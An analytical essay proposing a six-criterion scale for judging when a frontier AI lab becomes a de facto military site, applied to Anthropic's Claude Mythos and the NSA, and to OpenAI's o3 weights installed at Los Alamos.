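# Indicators that a frontier AI lab has become a de facto military site

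## The claim that dangerous AI appears first in civilian hands, and how to test it

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable at the time. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. All three have private owners, managers who answer to boards of directors, and mostly civilian customers.

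Much thinking about AI risk assumes that when a model first becomes able to do something seriously dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone design a pathogen, company employees will be in charge of it, not officers of an army or an intelligence agency. This civilian-first premise could stop being true while the company keeps its owners and its name. Testing it requires evidence of whether a lab has become a de facto military site, which is a privately owned lab where a military or intelligence body in practice makes the important decisions, or where managers make them on its behalf.

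The answer depends on what a lab produces. A model is a very large network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

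Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is far cheaper than training it. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent for getting about 750 words out of such a model. These prices are old, but the gap matters because someone who obtains the weights skips nearly all of the expense. According to RAND, that person then needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which it may be possible to work out from the weights. After that, nobody can restrict or monitor the use. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency inside the US Commerce Department, made the same point about weights that developers publish on purpose: the developer cannot take them back or see what people do with them. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which fit on a few hard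 drives, and a lab loses sole control of the model once someone else has a copy.

### Five claims inside one premise

The civilian-first premise sounds like a single claim. It is at least five, and each can fail while the others hold:

- Civilians build the dangerous capability.
- Civilians are the first people able to use it.
- A private board decides whether to release it.
- Outsiders can learn that it exists.
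- The staff can refuse the work, leave, and speak about it.

The evidence that civilians build frontier AI is strong, even though the available counts are incomplete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025, about 92% of the total, and one from academia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The largest private machine, xAI's Colossus, contained roughly $7 billion of hardware, while the most expensive government machines cost $600 million each. The Stanford figures come from a hand-picked list, the supercomputer data cover only 10 to 20% of existing machines, and a secret government machine would presumably appear in neither.

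Whether dangerous AI appears first in civilian hands affects which laws apply to it. Companies are subject to contract law, liability suits, export rules and whatever AI statutes a legislature passes. Secrecy and procurement law govern a weapons programme, which is overseen by officials and a few legislators with clearances. Anyone who hopes to make AI safer by regulating or persuading companies is assuming that companies are the ones building it.

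First use is a separate matter. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, says President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a new voluntary way for labs to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The access is for testing, but an agency testing a model's hacking ability has a working hacking tool during that time. The lab's staff have the model earlier, so in the narrowest sense civilians are still first, but that will not reassure a foreign government. If its analysts believe that an American intelligence service gets each new model a month before everybody else, they have good reason to treat the lab's research as weapons research, even if the lab's engineers don't see it that way.

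Boards still approve model releases, but they no longer do it alone. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that the latest and most powerful models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got nods from the government before wide release. A nod is much weaker than an order, and the difference matters mainly for who can object. Shareholders, customers, employees and journalists can all pressure a board, but anyone objecting to an agency's decision has to go to a court or a legislature, where the agency can reply that its reasons are secret.

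The claim that outsiders can learn what exists is already weak, for reasons unrelated to the military. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows least about systems that companies use internally and never sell. Military secrecy adds a further barrier. A court can order a company to disclose a commercial secret, and a legislature can require all companies to, but disclosing a classified secret without authority can be a crime. If outsiders can learn nothing about what exists, they cannot check the other four claims.

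The remaining possible check on state control is the lab's staff. The most detailed argument that they are an effective one comes from *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, a former frontier-lab engineer, who points out that California does not enforce agreements against joining a competitor and that many leading researchers are already rich. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government compels a lab to retrain its model, three or four key people resign within a month, teams reorganise around the gaps, investors become alarmed, and the state ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. The people treated as indispensable in this scenario are jhallard's own former colleagues. jhallard also describes how better coding models speed up the labs' work, which weakens the argument, because a lab that gets more of its work from models has less to fear from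 resignations.

The freedoms to refuse, to leave and to speak are also separate. An employee with a security clearance can resign and still be unable to tell anyone why.

### How a state gains control without buying anything

If the premise fails, it will probably fail gradually. AI policy researchers have used the term soft nationalization since 2024 for growing government control over a company through contracts, rules and pressure, without taking ownership. The mildest measures include reporting duties and inspections. Stronger ones include licences for large training runs, limits on who may be a customer, government seats on the board, and official control over who gets chips. The argument for expecting this instead of a takeover is that frontier AI is closely tied to some of the world's largest companies, and that a seizure would bring years of litigation and might destroy the American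 lead it was supposed to secure. A government can get most of what it wants by combining smaller measures, while keeping full nationalization as an option.

The term is too broad. If a reporting duty counts as the first step of nationalization, then banks and airlines have also taken that step, because they have reporting duties too.

The Cairo Review essay argues that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and expects it to escalate in three stages. In the first, visibility, labs report their large training runs and incidents, disclose their computing clusters and submit models for evaluation. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain access to training runs, hold back certain deployments, restrict the release of weights and have a say over who may use risky capabilities. In the third, operational integration, parts of development become classified, labs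 come to depend on defence and intelligence contracts, and the government directs some of their capacity while giving them priority for chips and electricity. The essay expects the government to seriously consider outright seizure only if these measures disappoint it or in a crisis. It considers the most likely outcome to be an industry like American arms manufacturing, with private shareholders, security clearances and priority for the government in an emergency.

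According to the essay, four things could speed it up: a model crossing a widely recognised danger threshold, officials hearing too late about a major training run, armed forces coming to depend on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

This is a reasonable forecast but a flawed measuring tool, because the stages don't arrive in order and a lab can be in several at once. Anthropic's Claude was already running in classified settings before the company's dispute with the Department of War in early 2026. The government had no standing right even to see new models at that time, so operational integration came before visibility. Stages can also be reversed. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and early access returned in June 2026 on a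 voluntary basis.

jhallard offers a shorter ladder: access, direction, control. The government first wants a model it already uses, with fewer restrictions. Then it wants the newest model. Then it finds that the newest model refuses some military tasks because of how the lab trained it, and demands a version that doesn't. That last demand differs in kind from the earlier ones, since the state is now telling the lab what to make.

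The furthest-reaching plans are for a single government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is wise. They include a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, a channel for staff to dissent, a separate audit team, and rules for an emergency halt. A comparison with the five claims shows that most of these measures would recreate by statute what the civilian arrangement is already supposed to provide: a board that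 can say no, people outside the project team who can find out what it is doing, and employees who can object.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leans against centralising because one project would concentrate too much power, though it calls the question very unclear. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later explored a centralised project that several governments would run together.

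Even this extreme has no clear boundary. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, the president can compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. A president might use it to direct so much computing power to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The result could be much the same, even though no company would change owners. People disagree about whether courts and Congress would allow this.

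### Six criteria and four levels

A usable test has to catch that kind of case, so it has to look at who decides what, not at who owns the shares. The scale below is a working tool. No government or lab uses it, and other people would draw the lines elsewhere. It assigns a level to each of six places where control could move from a lab to a state. At level 0, there is no link. At level 1, the government is a customer or a voluntary partner. At level 2, it can delay or shape what the lab does. At level 3, it decides and the lab cannot refuse.

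| Criterion | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of model weights | Only the lab and its commercial hosts hold them | An agency uses the model as a service, or keeps a copy under a contract the lab chose to sign | Officials set terms for where the weights sit and who may reach them | An agency holds the weights, and the lab's own staff need its permission |
| Classified work | None | A separate team does it, and the lab could close that team | Secrecy rules reach into the main research teams | The government classifies development of the main model |
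| Chain of command | Managers answer only to the board | Officials advise, and managers may ignore them | Officials can hold up or redirect projects | Officials give orders that managers must carry out |
| Control over release | The lab decides alone | The lab shows models to officials by choice | Officials can delay a release or attach conditions | No release happens without official permission |
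| Limits on publication | The lab keeps only its own trade secrets | The lab consults officials by choice | Officials can delay or cut what staff publish | Core research appears only with official approval |
| Dependence on military money | No military income | The lab could lose the income and keep its plans | Losing it would change what the lab builds | The lab could not go on training frontier models without it |

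To judge who has custody of a model, an outsider can look for announcements that it now runs on a government's own computers, contract terms on copying and deletion, and any sign that the lab can still switch it off. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights can use the capability on its own terms, since no supplier can withdraw it. jhallard calls access to an existing model a depreciating asset, because competitors will have something better within a quarter. Both are probably right, since a copy frees the agency from the lab for everything that model can do but gives it no control over the next one. A copy under a freely signed contract therefore rates only a 1 here, though anyone who cares more about present uses than about future models could fairly rate it higher.

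Classified work involves information that may lawfully be shared only with people the government has cleared. To do it, an American company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company may handle such information. Labs don't always announce classified work, but they list clearance requirements in job advertisements, and their customers publish contract notices. It matters which teams do the work. An isolated team can adapt a finished product for an agency without changing anyone else's work, but if the people who train the main model need clearances, the government has gained a say in who may train it.

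Chain of command comes closest to the definition of a military site and is the hardest of the six to observe. The test is whether someone in government can give a manager an order that the manager can't refuse. Officials with votes on the board, serving officers in management, or a legally binding order would be good evidence. Former officials are weak evidence. A retired director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, joined OpenAI's board, and The Cairo Review essay lists this among the facts that feed a Chinese belief that frontier AI is an American weapons project. The appointment may well feed that belief, but it doesn't show that anyone at the agency can give OpenAI an instruction.

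Control over release is documented in dates, public orders and company statements, but most of these records are uninformative while the lab and the government agree. If a lab shows its model to officials, they are content and the model comes out on schedule, then levels 1, 2 and 3 look the same to outsiders. Outsiders can tell the levels apart only when the two sides disagree. The same is true of the other criteria, so one documented refusal, with a record of what happened afterwards, is better evidence than many partnership announcements.

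Missing research papers are poor evidence that the government is limiting publication, because labs already withhold a lot of research for commercial reasons. Better evidence would be a contract clause that gives an agency the right to review drafts, employees' reports that officials asked for material to be removed, or several competing labs ceasing to publish on the same subject in the same month.

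Military contract awards are often public, and the useful number is their share of a lab's income. A $200 million contract could keep a small company in business but barely matter to a large one. Labs also need government help with chips, electricity and building permits, as The Cairo Review essay points out, and an official could use a permit as leverage as easily as a contract. On this scale, such pressure counts through its effects, such as a delayed release.

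The six levels are not added into a total. A lab with a 3 for chain of command, where a military body gives the orders, is a military site even if every other row is 0, while a lab with a 1 in every row is an ordinary government supplier.

### Whose hand is on the lever

The levels measure control by the state, and most of the state is not military. The US Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models with the labs' cooperation, is civilian. If Commerce had a full veto over releases, a lab could reach level 3 on that row and still be a civilian company under heavy regulation, as drug makers are. The NSA is part of the Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense has used for itself since September 2025. If the NSA held the same veto, the implications for the premise that dangerous AI appears first in civilian hands would be quite different.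 Each level therefore needs a note identifying which body holds the power.

That note will sometimes be wrong. Commerce might issue an order blocking a release, on its own letterhead, because the NSA asked it to. The definition of a military site includes decisions made for a military body in order to cover such cases, but an outsider will often see only the letterhead.

Ownership complicates the question further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that in June 2026 President Trump was open to the government taking part-ownership of AI labs. A government shareholding would make a lab partly public, but would not in itself make it military. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that the state take over the big labs if they fail financially and run them as national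 laboratories under democratic control. The claim about private boards would then no longer hold, and outsiders could be better informed than they are now.

### What stays out of sight

All of this relies on visible evidence, which a competent secret programme doesn't leave. Grogan predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified national-security track whose capabilities the public cannot see or measure. If that is correct, a lab could score 0 or 1 on all six rows while the important decisions are made under a secret agreement.

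This has only partial answers. One is that each level is a minimum. Later revelations are unlikely to lower a documented 3, but a 0 means only that nobody has found anything yet.

Training a frontier model in secret is also much harder than running one in secret. In March 2025 the leading machine for training needed 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese manufacturer makes almost every leading AI chip. A government secretly competing with the frontier labs would have to hide both its chip supply and its power use. A hidden copy of a finished model needs only some hard drives and a modest computer room. The checklist therefore has a fair chance of catching a military that secretly builds frontier models, but very little chance of catching one that secretly uses them. Secret training is harder to detect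 if the agency rents its computing from a commercial data centre, where one more large customer attracts no attention.

A test built on public evidence also penalises openness. The Cairo Review essay reports no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, while the American labs' ties to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are publicly documented. The Chinese labs may really be less involved, or it may be that contracts, leaks and lawsuits often reveal such ties in the United States but seldom do in China. A gap of one level between an American lab and a Chinese one could come entirely from this difference in disclosure, so the scale is more reliable when it compares a lab with the same lab a year earlier.

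## Claude Mythos, a hacking capability that a private company found first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model is the strongest recent case for the civilian-first premise because, as far as outsiders know, no military body ordered it and the company's managers chose who could use it.

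Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described thousands of software flaws that the developers had not known about. Mythos Preview had found them within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Another flaw, in video software, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times.

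Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports Mythos Preview's abilities and safety tests, includes results from tests of hacking skill. In one test, CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's best model. It also solved each of 35 puzzles from hacking contests in all ten attempts, which mostly shows that this set of puzzles has become too easy.

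The Firefox result is more striking because Mythos Preview reliably turned known flaws in the browser into working attacks, which Opus 4.6 had done only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview could also use four separate flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic ran this test without some of the browser's normal defences, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which newer versions of Firefox no longer have.

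Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that some people took the whole release for a publicity stunt. The best evidence against that view is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, because the institute is a British government body with nothing to sell. It found that the model was a step up over earlier ones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports the institute's finding that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges and completely took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. That attack took 32 steps, and no model had finished it before. The simulated network had no defenders or security monitoring, so the result is weak evidence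 of what the model could do against a well-guarded one.

Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos's hacking ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, which its commercial customers pay for. It did not set out to build a hacking tool. This is probably the best argument that civilian labs will keep getting such capabilities first, since training a model to program better also makes it better at hacking, whether or not a government has asked for that.

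Anthropic also decided on its own to withhold the model. According to the system card, the company's written policy on when a model is too risky to release did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back. No law required it either, so the managers could have decided otherwise. Fortune (2026) quoted Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who was struck by the reliance on "a handful of private actors who aren’t accountable to the public".

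### Who had it, and when

The table counts days from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic first let its staff use an early version. "By" marks the latest possible date.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Who | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic's staff begin using the model | Documented by Anthropic |
| Around mid-March | About 20 | The first partner companies use it | Documented by Anthropic, without an exact date |
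| By 29 March | 33 | Senior US officials hear of its hacking ability | Reported; Anthropic later confirmed talks but gave no dates |
| Before 7 April | Under 42 | Unnamed government organisations test it | Documented by Anthropic |
| By 19 April | 54 | The NSA uses it | Reported, from unnamed sources |
| By 5 May | 70 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches it | Reported, with some support from British government tests |
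| 2 June | 98 | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations | Documented by Anthropic |
| 9 June | 105 | The public gets Fable 5, a version with hacking blocked | Documented |
| By 7 July | 133 | The main US civilian cyber defence agency uses it | Reported, from unnamed sources |

Before the first date, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, which it had never done for an earlier model, to check that this one would not damage the company's own systems. The public knew nothing about the model for the next month. Then Anthropic left draft blog posts in an unsecured data store, and *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed on 26 March that the model existed and that selected customers were already trying it. Outsiders would have learned of the model in April anyway, but this mistake meant they learned of it weeks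 earlier.

On 7 April Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said that more than 40 other organisations had access. Many partners had been using the model "for several weeks", which is where the mid-March estimate comes from.

It is less clear when officials first heard about the model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely. Fortune, citing Axios, wrote on 10 April that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier. That would mean they began by about 10 March, but Fortune may have been referring loosely to the 29 March article. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, also cited a source who said that Anthropic briefed senior officials before the release.

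Some parts of government had the model while others had to wait for it, which would be unlikely if the government controlled the lab. Anthropic's system card lists unnamed government organisations among the outside testers, and the British institute is probably one of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said on 21 April that the US Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly another, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks and power plants from hackers, had received a briefing but no access. Semafor reported in mid-April that the Treasury was seeking access. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), several agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use the model, and the office said it was looking into it. CISA had to wait until the summer, when Stanciuc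 (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, reported that it was using the model to look for bugs.

OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that unauthorised users gained access to the model in the spring through an outside contractor. If this is correct, they had access before CISA did.

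Anthropic's lead over its rivals was short. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described GPT-5.5, a model from another private company, in early May as matching Mythos. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both models were well above the British institute's trend line, which was already based on hacking ability doubling every 4.7 months. A newer version of Mythos then moved ahead again. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

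Anthropic (2026) described Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Three days after the launch, US export controls led the company to withdraw both temporarily. Anthropic still offers the newest Mythos only to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, while anyone can buy Fable 5.2. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for different tiers of access.

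### What the NSA did with it

The first report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview came on 19 April, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cited two unnamed sources. One of them said that other parts of the Department of War were using it too. Neither made clear what the model was being used for. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story.

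Better evidence of defensive use came in June, when Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. The official said the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system so that its owner can repair it. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also cites an official giving this account. The official who corrected Warner disputed how much the model broke into, and how fast, but accepted that the NSA was using it. The defensive use is therefore fairly well established, though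 the evidence is officials' remarks rather than a published contract.

The evidence for offensive use is weaker. In early June the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), the engineers help the agency use the model and adapt it for specialised purposes, and the sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks. The sources did not know whether the engineers take part in live operations.

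This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's system card, which states that partners receive Mythos Preview "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only". Either the Financial Times' sources were wrong or the NSA has a separate agreement. Defense One's reporting offers some support for the latter. When parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June, a source said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements, while its red teams lost access because their permission had come through Project Glasswing, the partner programme. This suggests that the NSA had access under two separate arrangements, but nobody has published the terms of either.

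The Pentagon had formally blacklisted Anthropic in early March, about a month before the announcement, after the company refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Accounts differ on whether the use of Mythos by the NSA, which is part of the same department, broke the ban. Tom's Hardware treats the company as barred from serving any part of the department, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* states that the ban did not cover delivery to the NSA.

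The quarrel is good evidence that the Pentagon did not command Anthropic, because the department would not need to blacklist a company it could give orders to. But it does little to show that Anthropic was keeping its distance from the military. The company refused one set of contract terms and, if the reports are right, sent engineers to the department's signals intelligence agency within about three months. In April, Axios quoted an administration official as saying, "All the intel agencies use Anthropic."

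Whether the engineers' presence indicates that the NSA controls Anthropic depends on who gives the instructions. Arms makers send technicians to air bases without putting the air force in charge of their factories. Nothing in the reports suggests that the NSA can tell Anthropic what to train next. But if the engineers have built a version adapted to the agency's work, its first users were probably intelligence officers, even though civilians used the general model first.

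### A lead of a few weeks

The NSA was using Mythos no more than 54 days after Anthropic's staff first did. One of Axios' sources said the agency was among the unnamed organisations with early access. If it received the model at the same time as the first companies, it got access about three weeks after Anthropic's staff.

Legislatures and regulators can't do much in that time, but a lab can. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave software makers a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If an intelligence agency had made the discovery, it might have repaired some of those flaws and kept others for its own use. It therefore made a practical difference that a civilian company found the capability first, even if its lead lasted only weeks.

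Restricted release also affects which governments get a capability after the lab does. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, which was publicly available, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and Axios reported that the AI handled 80 to 90% of the tactical work. When a lab sells a model to everybody, hostile governments can get it as soon as everyone else. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release to prevent that, which also gave the American and British governments the capability before other states, at least through official channels.

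Public remarks by American officials are weak evidence about whether an intelligence agency already had something like Mythos. Most officials would not know about a secret programme, and the few who did would talk as if it didn't exist. In the spring, officials talked as if no agency had such a capability. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House was drawing on the NSA's expertise to understand the danger. At a conference in May covered by MeriTalk, the Pentagon cyber official Paul Lyons called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us", and Lorrie King of the White House cyber office said that companies often outpace governments.

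The NSA's conduct is better evidence. If the agency had owned a comparable tool, it would probably have used it to find and fix flaws in the government's classified systems, leaving less for Mythos to discover. It would also have had less reason to bring in engineers from a company its own department had blacklisted. Neither point is conclusive. Intelligence agencies keep programmes apart, so the people who test American networks may never see the tools used to attack foreign ones. And an agency with a secret model would still want to study a commercial one, if only to learn what its adversaries will soon have.

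The NSA already employs some of the best hackers in the world to break into well-defended networks. The capability Anthropic appears to have had first was a way to do much of that work cheaply, in bulk and without experts.

A secret equivalent of Mythos could leave evidence in old computer logs. Mythos and its users have found many flaws that software makers did not know about before 2026, and investigators could check whether earlier attacks exploited them. A few matches would suggest skilled human hackers, but hundreds across unrelated software, all traceable to one agency, would be hard to explain without AI. Other signs would be that an agency reported flaws to software makers before February 2026 faster than its staff could have found them, or that budget papers, an inspector general's report or sworn testimony showed that such a tool existed in 2025. The more likely secret is an existing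 model that an agency quietly adapted, which investigators could not detect by looking for missing chips and electricity.

Mythos rates a 1 on the scale of control for custody of model weights up to early June. The NSA is a military body, but it apparently had the model because Anthropic agreed. The strongest reason to rate it higher is the reported adaptation for offensive work, if that involved a copy that Anthropic can neither monitor nor switch off and government rules on which Anthropic staff may access it.

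Control over release also rates a 1 for the April launch, since Anthropic chose to brief officials and made the decision itself. Later events make a case for a 2. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the White House rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access, partly because officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Anthropic added its 150 organisations in June, after working for several weeks with the government and others. If the Journal is right, by May officials could already delay a release, though these were White House officials, not military ones.

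## OpenAI's model weights at Los Alamos

Nobody has published the terms on which the NSA got Claude Mythos. OpenAI's delivery of model weights to the American nuclear weapons programme about a year earlier is better documented, because both sides announced it.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and an armed escort brought locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, to be installed on a supercomputer called Venado. These details come from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026 after a visit to the laboratory. The official announcements don't mention briefcases, but they confirm that the model runs there.

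In January, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) set out a plan to install a reasoning model on Venado with Microsoft. Scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) would share it. Los Alamos said at the time that Venado would move to a classified network. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado had moved and was running o3.

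The scientists type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses ChatGPT. Los Alamos said they would use Venado to study how plutonium ages and how to safeguard against biological threats. According to Vox, the move was for weapons research. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, so the laboratories check the stockpile with simulations and with records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

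OpenAI had described the nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases", with advice from OpenAI researchers who have security clearances. A year later Mike Lang, the head of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI tools could help find a safer high explosive and make weapon components cheaper to produce. Lang was talking about AI in general, and OpenAI may have agreed to these uses, since maintaining a stockpile is hard to separate from improving it. Only people with clearances would know whether the company has ever turned down a use, so the promised review is weak evidence that OpenAI still has a say.

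OpenAI released o3 to ordinary subscribers in April 2025, about a month before the weapons laboratory received it, which supports the civilian-first premise. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role".

### What a weapons laboratory scores

Los Alamos is also a good test of the scale because it is an acknowledged weapons laboratory whose staff work for a private employer. If the six criteria didn't place it at or near the top, they would be flawed.

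The Department of Energy owns the Los Alamos site, which covers almost 40 square miles. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab* lists designing and producing nuclear weapons among its priority roles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for those weapons, hires a contractor to run the lab. The department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) names the contractor as Triad National Security, made up of the research organisation Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University. Triad employs about 13,200 of the roughly 14,150 people who work at Los Alamos, and its contract ends in October 2028.

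NNSA sets Triad's goals each year, grades the results and pays a fee that depends on the grades. According to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), about $28 million was at stake in the year to September 2025, and Triad earned 89% of it. The goals are detailed. One required the plutonium facility to run around the clock four days a week. NNSA can also interrupt the work. In July 2025 it ordered a pause, citing "administrative priorities", which disrupted Triad's installation of equipment for processing plutonium.

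Congress funds Los Alamos through the Department of Energy. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) list $5.13 billion for the lab in 2026 and a request for $6.75 billion for 2027. A breakdown by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, assigns 86% of the total requested for 2027 to nuclear weapons.

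Staff who handle weapons secrets need a Q clearance from the Department of Energy. Reviewers also check what the laboratory publishes. Even the press release about o3 has a reference number beginning with LA-UR, the laboratory's mark for documents approved for unlimited release.

| Criterion | Level | Reason | Strongest ground for a different level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of model weights | 3 | Models and weapons data on the classified network sit on government property, and staff need clearances to reach them | 1 for o3, because OpenAI has its own copy |
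| Classified work | 3 | The government classifies the main product, weapon designs | 2, because the laboratory also does a lot of open science |
| Chain of command | 3 | NNSA sets the goals and can halt work | 2, because Triad's managers are private employees and could give up the contract |
| Control over release | 3 | Triad needs NNSA's consent to ship hardware such as sensors that detect nuclear explosions | 2, because open research faces fewer controls |
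| Limits on publication | 3 | Weapons research needs official approval | 2, because much other research appears in journals |
| Dependence on military money | 3 | The laboratory could not continue without the weapons budget | 1, if only money from the Department of War counts |

This test has to consider what the money is for as well as who pays it, as the bottom row of the table shows. Nuclear Watch New Mexico estimates that all customers outside the Department of Energy, including the Pentagon, the FBI and the CIA, together pay Los Alamos about $225 million a year, roughly 3% of its budget. Someone who counted only the Pentagon's payments would conclude that a nuclear weapons laboratory hardly depends on military money.

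NNSA is also hard to classify. It is legally a civilian agency, and Congress deliberately put atomic weapons under civilian management in 1946. But it makes weapons for the armed forces, so it counts as military on this scale. Anyone who gives more weight to its legal status would call Los Alamos a state laboratory instead of a military one.

Triad's private status makes little difference. If Triad left in 2028, NNSA would hire another contractor, and the land, machines and secrets would stay at Los Alamos. OpenAI, by contrast, would still have its staff, its research and its own copies of its weights if it ended its work with the laboratory.

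### Four kinds of control over weights

A kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place, so a government that takes it deprives the previous holder. Weights cost almost nothing to copy. A government that "controls" them may therefore be able to do any of four things:

- hold a copy;
- run the copy;
- retrain it;
- stop the developer from using its own copy.

A government's possession of a copy of the weights can mean very little. If a company deposits encrypted weights in a government safe and keeps the key, officials have a backup they cannot use.

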